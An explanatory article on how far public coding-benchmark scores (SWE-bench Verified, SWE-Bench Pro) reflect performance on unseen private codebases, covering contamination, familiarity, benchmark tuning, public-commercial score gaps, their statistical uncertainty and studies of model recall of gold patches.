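# What model performance on unseen private codebases reveals about public benchmark validity

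## How coding models are tested, and why unseen code matters

Coding benchmarks are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks that AI developers use to compare how well their models write software. The best-known ones draw their tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read on GitHub. Language models are trained on very large collections of public text and code, so a model's training data may well include the project's code, and perhaps the answer too. Most professional programmers work on companies' private code, where models tend to score lower. The size and cause of this gap affect how far firms can rely on public scores when choosing a coding tool, and how far forecasters can rely on them when estimating when AI will automate AI research.

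### One task from start to finish

A software project keeps its files and their change history in a repository, and the code in the repository is called the codebase. A user who finds a fault files an issue, which is a short written report. A programmer who has a fix then submits a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before they merge it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds its test tasks from issues that were already fixed this way. The model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the codebase from just before the fix, and must write its own fix.

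One such task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which converts text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code read the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the issue as an example of a sound task, because the report is short and includes the line that triggers the crash.

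The model works inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that passes it instructions, runs its commands, returns the output and stops it at a set limit of turns or cost. The model and scaffold together make an agent. A competent agent would search the codebase for `kernS`, run the offending line to reproduce the crash, find the path through the function that leaves `kern` without a value, edit a few lines and try again. The research group Epoch AI describes a typical setup on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch gives the model a command line and two editing tools, and limits it to 2 million tokens of new input and output (a token is a fragment of a word). Epoch also cuts off network access and deletes all change history dated after the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

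Scoring begins once the agent stops. A separate program takes a clean copy of the snapshot, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's change and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail before a correct fix and pass after it. In the SymPy task, one of them feeds `kernS` the expression from the issue and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). The pass-to-pass tests must pass both before and after the change, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. Both sets stay hidden from the agent, which gets credit only if every test passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the agent gets credit, with one attempt per task. Nobody reviews the quality of the agent's change or compares it with the gold patch, the human-written change that closed the issue.

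### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

To build the original collection, Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and dropped any case that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. Of the 2,294 remaining tasks, 850 come from the web framework Django and 11 from Flask, a smaller web framework. The average codebase has about 438,000 lines and the average human fix edits 33, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

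In 2023, language models failed at almost all of these tasks. Claude 2, the best model in the paper, resolved 1.96% of them. It had no tools and saw only the files that a keyword search had added to its prompt. Even when given the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved only 4.8%.

Popular projects were a reasonable choice because they tend to be better maintained, with clearer guidelines for contributors and more thorough tests. Automatic marking requires thorough tests. But the code, issues and fixes from popular projects are also the most likely to appear in training data.

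Many SWE-bench tasks proved defective. In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers checking each task. The organizers discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, such as a description too vague to act on or a test that might fail a correct answer. From the rest they assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that became the standard benchmark for coding models. Brand and Denain (2025) pointed out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the set is narrow: Django supplies nearly half the tasks, five projects supply over 80%, and around nine in ten of the fixes would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

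The best models now solve nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI runs nearly every model in the same minimal scaffold, and on 1 September 2026 the leaderboard on its *SWE-bench Verified* page had Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so first and third place were four tasks apart, and the leader failed 15. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. OpenAI had already stopped reporting its own scores in February because of leaked solutions and faulty tests, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

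### What a score is evidence for

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the ability in question, and reports weaknesses in almost all of the articles. Under this definition, the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes content validity (whether the tasks cover the field) from predictive and ecological validity (whether scores support claims about future or real-world behaviour). A benchmark can produce consistent scores and still be weak in all three kinds of validity.

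Defective tests aside, a leaderboard score measures how many of these 500 tasks a model solves. Readers easily confuse this with how well the model would do in a repository it has never seen, which is what a company needs to know before using it on its own code. The score supports only an inference about that, from twelve famous projects to code that may be very different. Brand and Denain doubted the inference in 2025. They argued that models have probably seen these projects in training and know their architecture, their style and even particular issues, so the benchmark may be easier than a closed codebase of similar complexity. That is plausible, but confirming it and measuring the difference requires code that the models have not read.

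### Three kinds of exposure

A model, or the agent around it, can have met a test beforehand in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

The plainest case is exposure to the task and its solution, usually called contamination when it happens through training data. The issue, the discussion beneath it and the gold patch are all on GitHub. Some gold patches are so small that a model has very little to remember. In one Django task, usernames could end with a line break, and the fix replaces one end-of-text symbol in each of two search patterns. Models can also recall a task to different degrees. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) showed models issues piece by piece, without access to the code, and graded their responses by how much they recalled. At the lowest level, the model recalls nothing useful. At higher levels it names the affected files, then describes the logic of the repair,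 and at the highest it produces actual lines of the patch or details of the tests.

A subtler form of exposure is familiarity, which here means knowing a repository's layout, names and conventions without necessarily having seen the particular bug. Even an issue filed in Django tomorrow would test models on a project they already know. In an early check, Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, given the right files, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers took this as a promising sign that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing a later version of the code. With scores that low, the check could have detected little, and it could not have detected familiarity at all because both groups of tasks came from the same twelve projects.

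An agent can be exposed to a benchmark through repeated tuning, even if no tasks leak into the model's training data. Developers run the agent on the public tasks, keep any change to its prompts, tools or retry rules that raises the score, and discard the rest. After enough rounds, the agent is tuned to those particular tasks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, counts this as exposure even if the model itself has not changed, and warns that a private set becomes less useful as a test in the same way if developers use it often enough.

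Company code that has never left the company starts out free of all three.

### Two gaps

The obvious measurement is to run one model on public tasks and on unseen private tasks, under the same conditions, and subtract:

public-private gap = score(public) − score(private)

SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark that contains both open-source tasks and unreleased tasks from company code, makes this subtraction possible. Interpreting the result is harder, because a positive gap has four possible causes:

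1. Exposure, of any of the kinds above, raises the public score.

2. Faulty tests can pull either score down. When OpenAI's reviewers weeded out defective tasks, GPT-4o's best result went from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. The model was the same, and scores rose within individual bands of difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks does not explain all of it. A private set with less screening behind it would produce a lower score for reasons unrelated to the model.

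3. The agent set-up can favour one set of tasks over the other. Scaffolds matter a great deal: OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold, and Epoch AI saw its scores on Verified rise significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. Holding the scaffold fixed helps, but a scaffold that developers have polished on public Python projects may still cope badly with a company's build system.

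4. The code and the tasks may really differ. Private tasks may involve other programming languages, larger changes or vaguer requests, and a model would then score lower on them even if it had read neither codebase.

For a company that wants to know how an agent will do on its own code, the cause hardly matters, and the public-private gap is a reasonable thing to look at. For anyone asking whether public scores are inflated, it is the wrong number. Jarmak proposes a narrower comparison for that purpose, against a matched control, a set of never-released tasks with the same difficulty and form as the public set:

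inflation gap = score(public) − score(matched control)

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the public set has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, while the private set has 20 easy and 80 hard. The tests are sound, and the scaffold is the same throughout. Model A has had no exposure of any kind. It resolves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones in both sets, so it scores 72 + 8 = 80 on the public set and 18 + 32 = 50 on the private set. Model B resolves 70% of new easy tasks and 45% of new hard ones, so it scores 14 + 36 = 50 on the private set. It would score 56 + 9 = 65 on new tasks with the public set's mix, but it scores 80 on the public set because exposure lets it resolve another 15 tasks.

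| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public set | 80% | 80% |
| Private set | 50% | 50% |
| Matched control | 80% | 65% |
| Public-private gap | 30 points | 30 points |
| Inflation gap | 0 points | 15 points |

The two models have the same public and private scores, but exposure explains none of Model A's gap and half of Model B's. The matched control makes it possible to separate exposure from difficulty because it has the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the public set, so subtracting the control score from the public score removes the effect of difficulty. The subtraction also removes the effect of faulty tests and set-up problems, provided the control has them at the same rate, but it does not remove chance variation. With 100 tasks in each set, Model B's 15-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points (treating the tasks as independent), so an evaluator would want more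 tasks, and several runs of each, before relying on it.

Even when the numbers are large enough, the inflation gap does not separate the three kinds of exposure, as Jarmak acknowledges, and it is only as good as the matching. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) compared results on Verified with results on other issues from popular Python projects. Jarmak objects that the comparison did not establish that the issues were equally hard, so part of the advantage on Verified may reflect a difference in difficulty.

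Some studies outside repository work have matched public and private tests more closely. Jarmak cites Haimes and colleagues, who in 2024 built statistically matched copies of a question-answering benchmark and found that models scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. The same year, Zhang and colleagues wrote a private counterpart to a school arithmetic test. Some models scored up to eight points lower on it, while many of the leading models dropped little. Neither figure applies to coding, but the variation between models suggests that no single adjustment will correct a whole leaderboard.

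A matched control for SWE-bench Verified would need tasks like those from Django and SymPy, which are short Python fixes with clear bug reports. There is no reason to expect a company's codebase to contain similar tasks, so a test on company code shows a public-private gap without separating its four causes.

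## The measured gap between public and company code

The most direct evidence comes from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark with published scores on both open-source and company code. All nine models tested on both in what appear to be matching conditions scored lower on the company tasks, by between 1 and 16 points. Most of these differences have a margin of error of 4 to 7 points, and for four models the true difference could be zero. Much wider gaps have also been reported, some above 30 points, but they come from comparing runs that had different limits.

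### How Scale built the tasks

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Average per repository | Code | Tasks released? | Scores published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | 66 | Open source | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | 72 | Open source | No | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | 15 | Company-owned | No | Yes |

The public and held-out sets come from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale expects the legal risk to deter AI companies from training on this code, although anyone can still download it.

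The company code has several origins. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, list firms that Scale had acquired, startups that its employees had founded, and codebases that it bought. They describe the companies as early-stage startups, so the scores are weak evidence about the larger and older codebases of established firms. They also write that each repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks, which keeps a model from gaining much by being good at one project. That cannot be true of the commercial set, where 18 repositories share 276 tasks. (Scale's leaderboard now calls this the private set.)

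Deng and colleagues built tasks from commits, the individual saved changes in a repository's history, whereas SWE-bench started from issues and pull requests. They looked for two consecutive commits where the newer one fixed a bug or added a feature, and also added tests that failed on the older code. The agent started from the older commit. They split the changes in the newer one into the tests and the gold patch. Software engineers then built an environment in which the project would install and run. The team ran each set of tests three times, dropped any test that did not pass consistently, and had annotators remove fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or had little to do with the task.

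Commit messages are often too short to work from, so people rewrote every task description. Each description has a problem statement in the style of an issue, a list of requirements and, where necessary, an interface that names the functions and classes the tests use. One public task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to create a web page for every published book. Its problem statement describes adding Google Books as a fallback source when other book data is missing. The requirements are much more specific. For example, the agent must write a function called `stage_from_google_books`, and the code must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. An agent could hardly guess that function name, and a test that calls the function would fail if the agent named it anything else.

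The added detail raises scores substantially. When Deng and colleagues gave models only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that require particular names and behaviour and so reject other valid solutions. If annotators specified the company tasks slightly more or less fully than the public ones, that difference alone could create or hide a gap of several points.

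The tasks are also bigger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and Deng and colleagues excluded trivial edits of up to ten lines, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two changed lines. At launch, the best models resolved over 70% of Verified but only about 23% of the public set. Both sets contain only open-source code, so company code cannot explain this drop of nearly 50 points. Larger tasks probably account for much of it, though the tight limits on Scale's runs and the models' lower exposure to copyleft code may have contributed.

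### What each pair of sets could isolate

Scale built the public and held-out sets in the same way from the same kind of project, but it has not released the held-out task descriptions and tests. AI developers can therefore tune agents or train models on the public tasks but not on the held-out ones. A clearly higher score on the public set would suggest overfitting to the released tasks, the problem Deng and colleagues wanted to check for. The comparison would not detect familiarity with the code or memorization of the original fixes, because the code and change history behind both sets are open to anyone.

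Scale has released neither the held-out set nor the commercial set, so comparing scores on the two would remove the effect of tuning. The remaining difference would reflect whether models could have read the code, and any differences in difficulty, test quality and set-up.

The gap between public and commercial scores is the sum of these two comparisons:

public − commercial = (public − held-out) + (held-out − commercial)

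With scores on the public, held-out and commercial sets, an outsider could estimate how much of the gap comes from the release of the tasks and how much from everything else. But Scale Labs states on its *SWE-Bench Pro* public leaderboard page that the held-out set is reserved for internal evaluations and future analysis, and that its results will not appear there. Outsiders can therefore calculate only the total gap between the public and commercial scores. Scale already publishes commercial scores without releasing the tasks, so it could presumably do the same for the held-out set.

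### The first results, in 2025

Scale AI reported that Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% on the public set to 17.8% on the commercial set, and GPT-5's fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. All the runs used SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold. Scale AI's note on reproducing the results lists limits of 50 turns and $2 per task.

Three other models ran on both sets at launch. The public scores below come from an early copy of Scale AI's leaderboard. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied the commercial scores and margins (95% confidence intervals) from Scale's private leaderboard.

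| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 ± 3.0 | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.3 ± 3.1 | 14.9 ± 4.2 | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 ± 2.8 | 9.1 ± 3.4 | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 ± 2.5 | 10.1 ± 3.6 | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 ± 1.6 | 3.6 ± 2.2 | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

(Scale's announcement gives GPT-5's public score as 23.3% in one paragraph and 23.1% in another. The difference is one or two tasks.)

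Every model did worse on company code than on public code, losing between a fifth and a half of its public score. The drop is clearly larger than chance for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, but the margin of error includes zero for the other three. GPT-4o's score could not fall far because it resolved only about one public task in twenty.

Scale has explained the drop in two ways. In the announcement, its researchers call the commercial score "a measure of true generalization" and conclude that models are worse at solving new problems in commercial codebases. In the paper, Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater complexity of enterprise code. The results fit either explanation, but the first implies that public scores benefit from models' exposure to the code, while the second would hold even if models had never read any of it.

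### How unequal limits inflate the gap

Soon after launch, Scale reran models on the public set with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, because the original limits had held scores down. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. Its commercial score on Scale's private leaderboard is still the 9.1% from launch. Anyone who puts the two current figures side by side will find a gap of 33.6 points, most of which has nothing to do with company code:

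42.7 − 9.1 = (42.7 − 17.6) + (17.6 − 9.1) = 25.1 + 8.5

The looser limits account for 25.1 points, or three quarters of the apparent gap. A run that ends before the agent submits a change scores zero, and this happened often under the original limits. Deng and colleagues classified 533 of Sonnet 4's failed public runs and found that it had submitted nothing in 298 of them (56%), most commonly because it filled its context window or got stuck in loops. More turns would let some of those runs finish, but not all.

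GPT-5 shows the same pattern. Its current public score of 41.8% is 26.9 points above its commercial score, while its public score under the original limits, 23.3%, was 8.4 points above. The current score also used the "high" reasoning setting, whereas the earlier one used medium. On a page of initial results under the looser limits, Scale AI listed GPT-5 on high at 36.3%, 5.5 points below its current score.

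The abstract of the first version of *SWE-Bench Pro* gave best scores of 23.3% on public code and 17.8% on commercial code, a gap of 5.5 points. A summary of the paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference puts the top scores below 45% on public code and below 20% on commercial code. Comparing the two might suggest that the gap grew to about 25 points in less than a year. The summary does not give the run conditions, but its numbers fit a public run with 250 turns, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.7%, and a commercial run with 50 turns, where Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%, so the wider gap may reflect different run conditions.

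The 8.5-point gap for Sonnet 4 isn't necessarily its true gap, because a looser turn limit might narrow or widen it. An agent may need more turns to find its way around an unfamiliar codebase, so a tight limit could hurt it more on company code than on public code. Measuring the effect would require running both sets again with 250 turns, and Sonnet 4 has no commercial score at that limit.

### The 2026 scores

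Morph read Scale's private leaderboard on 14 September 2026 and found nine models added since launch. The table lists them alongside the public scores from Scale's page. Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 are Meta models.

| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Difference (points) | Run conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 | Same scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 ± 3.6 | 47.1 ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 | Same scaffold |
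| Muse Spark | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 44.7 ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 | Same scaffold |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 ± 3.6 | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 | Same scaffold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 32.2 | 13.9 | Scaffolds appear to differ |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.0 | 27.7 | 13.3 | Limits uncertain |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 | 6.1 | Limits uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 | 23.4 | 22.5 | Limits uncertain |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3 | 18.0 | 25.3 | Limits uncertain |

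Scale keeps a separate leaderboard for its private dataset, listed in the index of Scale AI's *Leaderboards*, but the 2026 commercial figures above come from Morph's copy. That copy seems reliable, since its public column agrees with Scale's page for all 25 models and its commercial scores for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 match those Scale announced in 2025.

The run conditions are harder to establish. Scale Labs puts an asterisk beside models that ran in mini-swe-agent, a newer scaffold from the makers of SWE-agent. Five models on the public leaderboard have one: the two Muse Spark models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Morph, all of these except Gemini also have one on the private leaderboard, so those four models give the best available comparisons. But Morph counted only three asterisks on the public leaderboard, where Scale's page now shows five, so its list for the private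 leaderboard may be incomplete too. Morph also gives no turn limits for the commercial runs.

The last five rows are not a reliable measure of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have run in a different scaffold on each set. The other four used the older scaffold on both sets, but their commercial runs may have had the 50-turn limit, as the launch runs did. Their public scores are also unreliable, because Scale's public leaderboard mixes limits. It greys out the rows that had 50 turns and a cost cap, and lists the rest as having 250 turns and no cap. GPT-5.2 scores 12 points below the older GPT-5 on that leaderboard, probably more because of run conditions than ability. Morph nonetheless calls Opus 4.5's 22.5-point drop the sharpest in its table and advises firms with private code to go by the commercial column. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 all drop further in the same table, though the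 limits account for most of the drop for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.

The change of scaffold makes 2025 and 2026 scores harder to compare. Scale AI found that mini-swe-agent and SWE-agent gave comparable results for Sonnet 4.5, but this finding covers only one model. All the public scores above come from the original 731 tasks. OpenAI has since audited those tasks, and Scale replaced them in September 2026 with a revised public split of 642.

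With those reservations, the average gap was 5.3 points for the five launch models and 10.2 for the four well-matched models of 2026. Models that resolve more tasks have more points to lose, so odds, the number of tasks solved for each one failed, are a fairer basis for comparison. GPT-5 solved 0.30 public tasks per failure and 0.18 commercial ones, a ratio of 1.7. For GPT-5.4 the figures are 1.45 and 0.77, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio ranges from 1.4 to 2.1 across the launch models and from 1.2 to 1.9 across the four from 2026, which gives no clear sign that the gap has grown or shrunk.

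### How uncertain the gaps are

Scale calculates its margins with the standard formula for a proportion, where *p* is the resolve rate and *n* the number of tasks:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For GPT-5.4 on the public set, *p* is 0.591 and *n* is 731, which gives 3.56 points. Its margin on the smaller commercial set is 6.03. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squares:

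√(3.56² + 6.03²) ≈ 7.0

GPT-5.4's gap is therefore 15.7 ± 7.0 points, or between about 9 and 23. Muse Spark 1.1's is 10.0 ± 6.3, or between about 4 and 16. Opus 4.6's is 4.8 ± 7.1, so Opus 4.6 might do anywhere from about 2 points better on company code to about 12 points worse.

Five of the eight published margins for the well-matched pairs do not quite fit the formula. Both of Muse Spark 1.1's margins are narrower than the formula gives, perhaps because Scale averaged several runs. With the formula's margins, its gap would be 10.0 ± 6.9, which still excludes zero. The commercial margins for the other three models fit the formula for about 260 tasks rather than 276, so Scale may have dropped some tasks from the later runs.

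A more serious problem is that the formula treats the 276 commercial tasks as independent, although they come from only 18 codebases. Tasks from the same codebase tend to be similarly difficult because they share a programming language, a build system and documentation, so another task from a codebase already sampled adds less information than one from a new codebase. Deng and colleagues saw this pattern in the public set, where no model scored above 10% in some repositories and some models scored above 50% in others.

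Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of tasks per repository, and ρ measures how alike the results within a repository are, from 0 (no more alike than any other tasks) to 1 (all pass or all fail together). Calculating ρ requires results for each repository. Suppose, for example, that ρ is 0.1, which is roughly its value when pass rates across repositories average 50% with a standard deviation of 16 points. The commercial margins would then grow by a factor of 1.6 and the public margins by a factor of 2.7. The public margins would grow more because the public set has more tasks but fewer repositories.

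| Model | Gap with published margins | Gap if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 10.0 ± 6.3 | 10.0 ± 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 ± 7.1 | 4.8 ± 13.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 ± 7.0 | 15.7 ± 13.6 |

With the wider margins, only GPT-5.4's gap would still exclude zero, and only narrowly. Those margins are right for a claim about open-source and company code in general, but would overstate the uncertainty in a claim about these particular tasks. Even for the general claim, they are valid only if the 18 startups are a random sample of companies, and in fact they are the ones whose code Scale owned or could buy.

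All nine models scored lower on the commercial set, which is good evidence that this set is harder for them than this public set. It is much weaker evidence about company code elsewhere, because the models all faced the same 18 codebases. If those happen to be unusually difficult, all nine scores fall together. If the models were independent tests and the two sets were equally hard, nine drops out of nine would happen by chance about once in 500 times, but the shared codebases mean the tests are not independent.

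Changes in rank need similar caution. GPT-5.4 is second on the public leaderboard and fourth on the commercial one. Morph presents this as a notable reshuffle, but only 3.7 points, or about ten tasks, separate second place from fourth on the commercial set. Scale's ranking rule places one model below another only if their margins of error do not overlap, so the top four commercial models would all share first place.

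GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code but trails it by 3.7 on company code, a swing of 10.9 points. This is some evidence of a real difference between the models, but it is borderline because combining the published intervals gives a margin of error of about 10 points. It is also the most striking of several possible comparisons. Task-by-task results would give a more precise answer, since both models attempted the same tasks and comparing them on each one would cancel out much of the variation in difficulty.

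### Newer models without a commercial score

The models with the best scores on the commercial set are no longer the newest. OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex, its coding agent, at the end of August 2026. As of 9 November, Morph found no Scale entry for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, has no score there either.

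Anthropic reports 89.9% for Opus 5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, notes that Anthropic's documentation specifies neither the scaffold nor the set of tasks. The scores developers get with their own scaffolds can differ widely from Scale's. GPT-5.2 Codex, for instance, scores 56.4% in OpenAI's set-up and 41.0% in Scale's. That 15.4-point difference is almost as large as the widest gap between public and company code among the well-matched pairs.

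Opus 5.5 would resolve roughly 83% to 88% of the commercial tasks if the 89.9% were a public-set score and the odds ratios from the four 2026 pairs still applied. Both assumptions are doubtful, and a single run by Scale on the 276 tasks would be better evidence than this estimate.

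## How much of a public score comes from having seen the code

Exposure to a benchmark raises a model's score only if the model remembers something from it and would have failed some tasks without that memory. It is easy to confirm that models remember parts of SWE-bench Verified, because they have recited fixes and named files without being shown them. It is much harder to test whether they would have failed tasks without that memory. In the most direct attempt, researchers disguised the codebases to make them harder to recognize, and three models' scores on the full benchmark fell by 6 to 11 points, though some of that drop may come from the disguise itself rather than from lost recognition.

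### What models can recall

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 raised the possibility that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model had apparently learned about the parameter from Django's release notes.

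To look for recall more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach depending on the answers. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new information about the task the answer contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not supplied the information.

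One task concerns Django's `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, a login function that queried the database even when it had no username to look up. GPT-5 supplied the task's ID and part of its title. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function. It also wrote the check `if username is None or password is None`, which matches the gold patch exactly, although the hint had not mentioned passwords.

OpenAI describes this answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check before the lines that look for the username under another field name, when it belongs after them. On a site where people log in with an email address, for example, the function could exit before reading the address. GPT-5.2 had memorized the wording of the fix, but its version would probably have failed the tests.

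Another of OpenAI's examples clearly shows that Claude Opus 4.5 had memorized code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew the fix. The model quoted a comment and several lines of Astropy's code word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the codebase before the fix, and any agent working on the task could have read them.

OpenAI found strong recall in all three models but did not publish how many tasks were affected. The probe also made recall easier than it is for an agent in a normal run, because GPT-5 could see the answer and had many attempts to elicit it from the models being tested.

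OpenAI ran the same process on SWE-Bench Pro and found that recall was much rarer and less detailed. No model produced a complete gold patch verbatim. This is partly expected because the benchmark's fixes are much longer than the two-line Django fix above.

In the recall experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in Verified, and recalled actual lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. The first figure includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which a programmer who knew Django well could often do from the issue alone. To separate memory from good guessing, researchers need to run the same test on issues the models have not seen.

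### Naming files inside and outside the benchmark

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed fixing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changed. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76%.

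The researchers repeated the test on 200 SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, on 217 mostly newer issues from the benchmark's own projects, and on 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The table averages the ten models' results, using the values in the paper's charts.

| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that mention no file path |
|---|---|---|
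| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

(The paper's text and charts disagree about the last two groups. For the other popular projects, for example, the text gives a maximum of 53% and the chart 56%.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized particular tasks and overfitted to the benchmark's twelve projects. The averages support the first claim better than the second. Models were about 17 points more accurate on Verified than on newer issues from the same projects, but no more accurate on those newer issues than on issues from other projects. The second comparison can't rule out that familiarity with a project's code raises scores, because models have probably read NumPy and pandas as thoroughly as Django. Testing that would require a comparison with obscure or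 private projects.

The age of the issues is a possible confound, since newer issues may involve more complicated parts of the code. Clearer writing is a less likely explanation for SWE-bench Verified's high score, because although OpenAI's reviewers selected its tasks partly for clarity, models did nearly as well on the rest of SWE-bench.

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got more striking results. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 named every file in the fix for 65% of Verified tasks, against 12% of issues from five other popular Python projects. Naming every file is easier in Verified, however, because most of its fixes change a single file. Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 73% of Verified tasks and 43% of the other issues.

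The researchers also gave the models a list of the repository's files. With that list, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 84% of the Verified tasks and for 87% of 109 tasks from the January 2025 edition of SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. It still did worse on the other comparison sets, at 69% and 74%. An agent can list a repository's files with one command, so remembering a path may help it much less than the issue-only test suggests.

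Liang and colleagues ran two further tests of whether models had memorized the code itself. In the first, they gave eight models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue from there. o3-mini exactly reproduced at least one section of the human fix in 11.7% of Verified tasks, the lowest share, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 31.6%, the highest. Some of those sections may be short and predictable, and the researchers did not run this test on newer tasks.

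The second test did compare Verified with newer issues from the same projects. The researchers removed the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the human one. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues. Some overlap is inevitable between two solutions to the same problem, but that should be true of both groups.

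Outsiders can search a model's training data only if its developer has released it. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a search that found 10.6% of Verified in the data used to train StarCoder, an open coding model. That is much less than the 65% in the recall experiment, but the search counted only copies of the benchmark's data, whereas the experiment counted any useful knowledge of a task.

### When a memory is worth a point

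A model can remember a fix and gain nothing from it, because a memory adds to the score only on tasks the model would otherwise fail. The gain can be written as:

points gained = 100 × r × (s₁ − s₀)

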